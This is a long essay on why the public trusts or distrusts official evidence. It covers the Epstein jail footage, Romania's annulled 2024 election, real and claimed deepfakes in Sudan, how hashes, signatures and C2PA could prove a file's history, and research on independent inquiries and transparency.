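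The camera's blind spots matter more than the cut in the footage. Epstein's cell door was out of view, and the stairs to his tier were partly obscured. The memo repeated the Justice Department Inspector General's statement that the camera would have captured anyone entering the tier from the common area. Five video forensics experts told CBS News that this was wrong. The footage shows an orange shape moving up the stairs at about 10:39 pm. The Inspector General had called it an unidentified officer, but an investigator wrote in a log that it "could possibly be an inmate", according to CBS reporting quoted by Political Wire (2026). CBS News' *Correction officer testifies she was not the orange shape* reports that a former officer has since told Congress it was not her.

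None of this is evidence of murder. The city's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide after an autopsy, and that ruling did not depend on the video. But the ruling is the only finding cited in the memo that came from outside the Justice Department. The department runs the jail, the prosecutors, the FBI and the Inspector General's office, so anyone who suspects the department has reason not to count their agreement as four independent opinions.

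Americans were already divided in the weeks after Epstein's death, when an Emerson College poll found that about a third believed he was murdered and about a third believed he died by suicide. In a later poll cited in Straight Arrow News' *‘Missing minute’ in Epstein surveillance video may not be missing*, 44% believed it was murder and 15% suicide, with the rest unsure. The polls used different samples, so they cannot show that the video changed anyone's mind. The doubts about the video arose without AI, because officials overstated what genuine footage showed and outsiders found this out.

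### An election annulled on intelligence reports

Romanians could check very little of the evidence behind the annulment of their 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had been in single figures in most polls, won the first round on 24 November with 23% of the vote. The constitutional court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified reports from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. On 6 December, with Romanians abroad already voting in the second round, the court annulled the whole election.

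The reports described some 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote, more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems, and about $381,000 that one supporter paid to TikTok users. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. The reports compared the campaign with Russian operations elsewhere but included no proof that Moscow had directed it.

Anyone could read Georgescu's spending declaration, and reporters could find many of the videos, but only TikTok and the intelligence services could establish who was behind the accounts. Later in December the investigative site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, which Iohannis once led, had paid for one of the online campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu. The party replied that somebody had diverted its campaign. Snoop's report showed that the published account was incomplete on a point that embarrassed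 the president's own side, though it did not clear Georgescu.

The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, responded in January 2025 with general advice that a court should not annul an election solely on classified intelligence, because outsiders cannot verify it, and should give precise facts and reasons. Declassifying the reports two days before the ruling met only part of that standard, since the underlying data stayed secret.

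Officials barred Georgescu from standing in the new election, held in May 2025. George Simion, a nationalist who supported him, lost the second round to Nicușor Dan by 46.4% to 53.6%. Simion conceded, then asked the court to annul that result too, on the same ground of foreign interference. The judges unanimously refused within days. A finding that outsiders cannot check had thus given the next loser an argument for annulment. The episode had little to do with deepfakes, but AI could cause the same difficulty by making networks of fake supporters cheaper to run, because companies and intelligence agencies would also hold the evidence against those networks.

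### Real and imagined fakes in Sudan

The Sudanese government is a party to the civil war that began in April 2023, and its channels have spread fakes. National television broadcast an AI-generated recording in which the rebel commander known as Hemedti appeared to plot with civilian politicians. A member of the public had made it, and others had already identified it as artificial. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) examines how people reacted on X to one fake recording and to one false claim that a recording was fake.

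An Israeli presenter posted the fake recording in March 2024. It seemed to capture the army's leader, General al-Burhan, ordering attacks on civilians. Of the 106 most-liked comments that Mohamed classified, 82% expressed distrust and 9% trust. But only about 10% of the reasons for distrust concerned AI, while 37% were attacks on the person who posted the recording. Another 16% came from people who accepted the recording as real and defended what the general seemed to say. Most of the distrustful commenters reached the right conclusion, but for reasons that would have led them to reject a genuine recording too.

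In July 2023, Mubarak Ardol, a politician embarrassed by a leaked recording, falsely claimed that AI had made it. Of 105 comments, 91% expressed disbelief in him or his statement and 2% expressed belief. The most common reason for disbelief was that AI could not yet imitate overlapping voices and insider jokes. That argument was sensible in 2023 but is much weaker now, so more people might believe the same denial today.

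These percentages describe popular comments on two posts, which one researcher classified by tone, so they may not represent Sudanese opinion. Mohamed cites a survey by the fact-checking organisation Beam Reports about a rumour that Hemedti was dead and that every video of him was fake. Of 378 people who had since seen a video of him, 53% thought it was real and 47% disbelieved it or were unsure. The best evidence against the rumour came from Hemedti's tour of African capitals, which began in late December 2023, when the offices of several presidents published their own pictures of the meetings. Anyone who still believed the rumour would have had to believe that several foreign governments were lying too.

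### What a signature on the jail video would prove

Provenance technology lets people check a file's history, and the jail footage is a good test of how much it would help. In August 2019, the FBI could have copied the recorder and run the copy through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters (64 for the common function SHA-256). It could then have published the string without revealing any footage. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different string, and nobody knows how to construct a second file that produces the same string. In 2025, anyone could have run the same function on the released file and compared the results.

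Because a hash does not show who published it, the FBI would add a digital signature, which it computes from the hash with a secret key and anyone can check with the matching public key. For a trusted timestamp, an outside service adds the date and time to the hash and signs both, so someone who fabricates a video in 2025 cannot date it to 2019 without the service's help. Since 1995, the company Surety has guarded against even that by publishing in the *New York Times* a hash that summarises its records. If anyone changed an old record, the records would no longer match the hash in libraries' copies of the newspaper.

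A single hash of the whole video would no longer match if officials cut a minute to protect another prisoner's privacy. They can avoid this by hashing each minute separately, then hashing the results in pairs, and repeating until one hash is left. The released footage ran from about 7:42 pm to 6:40 am, or 658 minutes, so ten rounds would be enough. Officials publish the final hash at the start. If they later withhold three minutes, they release the hashes of those minutes, and anyone can confirm that the other 655 are unchanged and see exactly where the gap is.

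The C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, also records editing. Software attaches a signed list to the file, giving its source files, the changes made and a hash of the result. For the jail video, the list could have shown that two clips were joined and the first was trimmed. WIRED worked this out from ordinary metadata, which anyone can alter or delete. A signed list would have been more reliable, and an FBI employee who saw it before publication might have reconsidered calling the video "raw".

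A valid digital signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the scene was real. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user showed that its multiple-exposure mode would sign a picture the camera had not taken. A signature also does not prove that officials released every relevant file, that the camera covered the cell door, or that the signer is honest.

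A valid signature can't rule out fabrication by the signer, and this limit matters most when people doubt the government itself. Suppose one viewer thinks that footage is 80% likely to be genuine, 15% likely to be an outsider's fake and 5% likely to be the government's. A valid FBI signature rules out the outsider and raises the viewer's confidence that the footage is genuine to 80 ÷ 85, or 94%. Another viewer starts with 50% for genuine footage, 5% for an outsider's fake and 45% for the government's. The signature raises this viewer's confidence only to 53%.

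An independent timestamp from August 2019 would do much more to convince the second viewer than a signature added six years later. Suppose this viewer thinks that nearly all the possible faking would have happened after that date, accounting for 40 of the government's 45 points and all 5 of the outsider's. The timestamp then leaves 50 points for a genuine recording against 5 for a fake, or a 91% chance that it is genuine. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning suggests that officials should publish a hash through an outside service within hours of seizing a recording, before they know which parts will be disputed.

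Adoption is uneven. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the coalition in 2021, Leica sold the first camera with the technology in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, attach the record to every photograph from their camera app. OpenAI adds it to generated images. But platforms often discard or hide the record. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a labelled AI video to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was artificial. A California law signed that month requires large platforms to show such records from January 2027 and makers of cameras and phones to offer them from 2028. The Justice Department's memo gives two links but no hash, although publishing a hash would have needed no new standard or equipment.

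### Who investigates

Technology cannot make people trust an investigator they distrust, so governments also try to choose investigators the public is more likely to trust. AP-NORC found that 55% of Americans think the president's political beliefs have a lot of influence on federal information, while 26% think the same of agency employees' beliefs. This suggests that people would trust an inquiry somewhat more if it were kept at a distance from the head of government, though the question was not about inquiries.

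Britain held two inquiries into the events of January 1972, when soldiers shot dead 13 people at a civil rights march in Derry, Northern Ireland. Lord Widgery, an English judge sitting alone, largely cleared the soldiers within three months, and the victims' families called his report a whitewash. The second inquiry, under Lord Saville, who sat with a Canadian and an Australian judge, took twelve years. It concluded in 2010 that none of the victims had posed a threat that justified shooting them. The families welcomed this report, perhaps because the inquiry was more independent, or perhaps because its conclusion matched what they had always said. Better evidence for the effect of independence would come from people who disliked Saville's conclusion but accepted it anyway.

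Putting both parties on an inquiry resembles having observers from both read the ballots. A member who signs a conclusion that hurts their own party is also speaking against interest, and sources who did so helped to persuade Republicans in the experiments by Carey and colleagues. The record of actual commissions is less encouraging, because balance between parties does little for people who suspect the whole government. Five Republicans and five Democrats wrote the report on the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they agreed on all of it. Two years later, a Scripps Howard poll found that 36% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that federal officials had assisted in the attacks or deliberately let them happen. The Warren Commission, which also included both parties, did not end suspicion either.

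A unanimous report may also hide doubts the public would want to know about. Senator Richard Russell, a member of the Warren Commission, did not believe its theory that one bullet had hit both Kennedy and the governor of Texas, but the published report contained no dissent. Most evidence on the effects of dissent comes from courts. James Zink, James Spriggs and John Scott found in a 2009 experiment that people accepted Supreme Court rulings more readily when the justices were unanimous. Michael Salamone found in 2014 that on prominent issues, a dissent could make a ruling easier to accept for people who disliked it, perhaps because it showed that somebody had argued their side. An inquiry into a disputed event resembles Salamone's prominent cases more closely, so a commission probably gains more by publishing a dissent than by negotiating a unanimous report.

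### Publishing the material

Publishing raw evidence can correct official findings. In 1989 a crush at the Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield led to the deaths of 97 Liverpool supporters, and police blamed the crowd. In 2012 an independent panel published more than 450,000 pages of records online. They confirmed 23 years of doubts about the government's evidence by showing that officers had altered 164 police statements, 116 of them to remove or change criticism of the policing. Courts then quashed the original inquest verdicts.

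Outsiders can also correct an inquiry that wrongly finds evidence of a conspiracy. The House Select Committee on Assassinations concluded in 1979 that Kennedy had probably died in a conspiracy, largely because its experts heard a fourth shot on a police radio recording. Steve Barber, a drummer in Ohio, listened to a copy that came free with a magazine and noticed a sheriff's voice on it. A National Academy of Sciences panel confirmed in 1982 that the voice placed the supposed shots about a minute after the assassination. The correction apparently persuaded few people, since belief in a conspiracy stayed above 70% in every Gallup poll until the early 2000s.

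Experiments also give reason for caution about openness. The Swedish political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht reported in *Do We Really Want to Know?* (2011) that showing people how officials set priorities in health care could make the process seem less legitimate to them. *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), by de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin, Peter Esaiasson and Mikael Gilljam, described decisions by representatives in schools. It found that openness could raise acceptance of the procedure, but that decision-makers who met in private and carefully justified their decision afterwards generally gained as much acceptance. Full openness did better only when people saw discussion close to the ideal of reasoned debate. A 2013 comparison of the Netherlands and South Korea by Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues found that transparency had weak and sometimes negative effects on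 trust in government.

Those experiments concerned policy choices by officials whom most participants had no particular reason to suspect. Careful reasons can replace openness only if people believe the reasons are honest. In the jail case, the memo carefully justified a decision made after a closed review, but its factual claims failed when outsiders checked them. A fall in trust caused by openness may also be warranted, as it was when the published Hillsborough records reduced trust that the police had not deserved.

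The stronger objection is that openness supplies material for suspicion even when officials are honest. Suppose a file contains 1,000 documents and each has a 1% chance of an innocent oddity, such as a wrong date or a missing page. The file will contain ten oddities on average, and the chance of it having none is about 1 in 23,000. A critic who searches will almost always find something and can present it without the rest of the file. After the Warren Commission published 26 volumes of hearings and exhibits, critics built much of their case from them. Their material included two frames of the Zapruder film that the commission had printed in the wrong order. Something similar is happening with the Epstein records. CBS News' *What's missing from the Epstein files?* reports that the Justice Department says it has released every document required by law, while reporters have identified numerous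 gaps. Some of the gaps may be innocent, but readers cannot tell which.

Withholding the files would not solve this, because people also find secrecy suspicious, and AP-NORC found that 71% of Americans consider it extremely or very important that factual information explain how it was gathered. Officials can instead report the oddities themselves. In mock-trial experiments in 1993, Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle found that damaging facts hurt a side less when its own lawyer revealed them first. Admitting uncertainty also does little harm to trust if officials are specific. In five experiments with 5,780 people, published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range around an estimate lowered trust in the number and its source only slightly, while saying vaguely that there was some uncertainty lowered trust more.

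For the jail video, this would have meant a memo that described the file as two recordings joined at midnight, explained the cut, and published the hashes of the originals. The memo would also have stated that the camera did not show the cell door and covered only part of the stairs, and that investigators disagreed about the orange shape. Some readers would have quoted those admissions as proof of a cover-up, but WIRED and CBS would have had much less to expose, and a false claim about the footage would not have distracted from the medical examiner's ruling.
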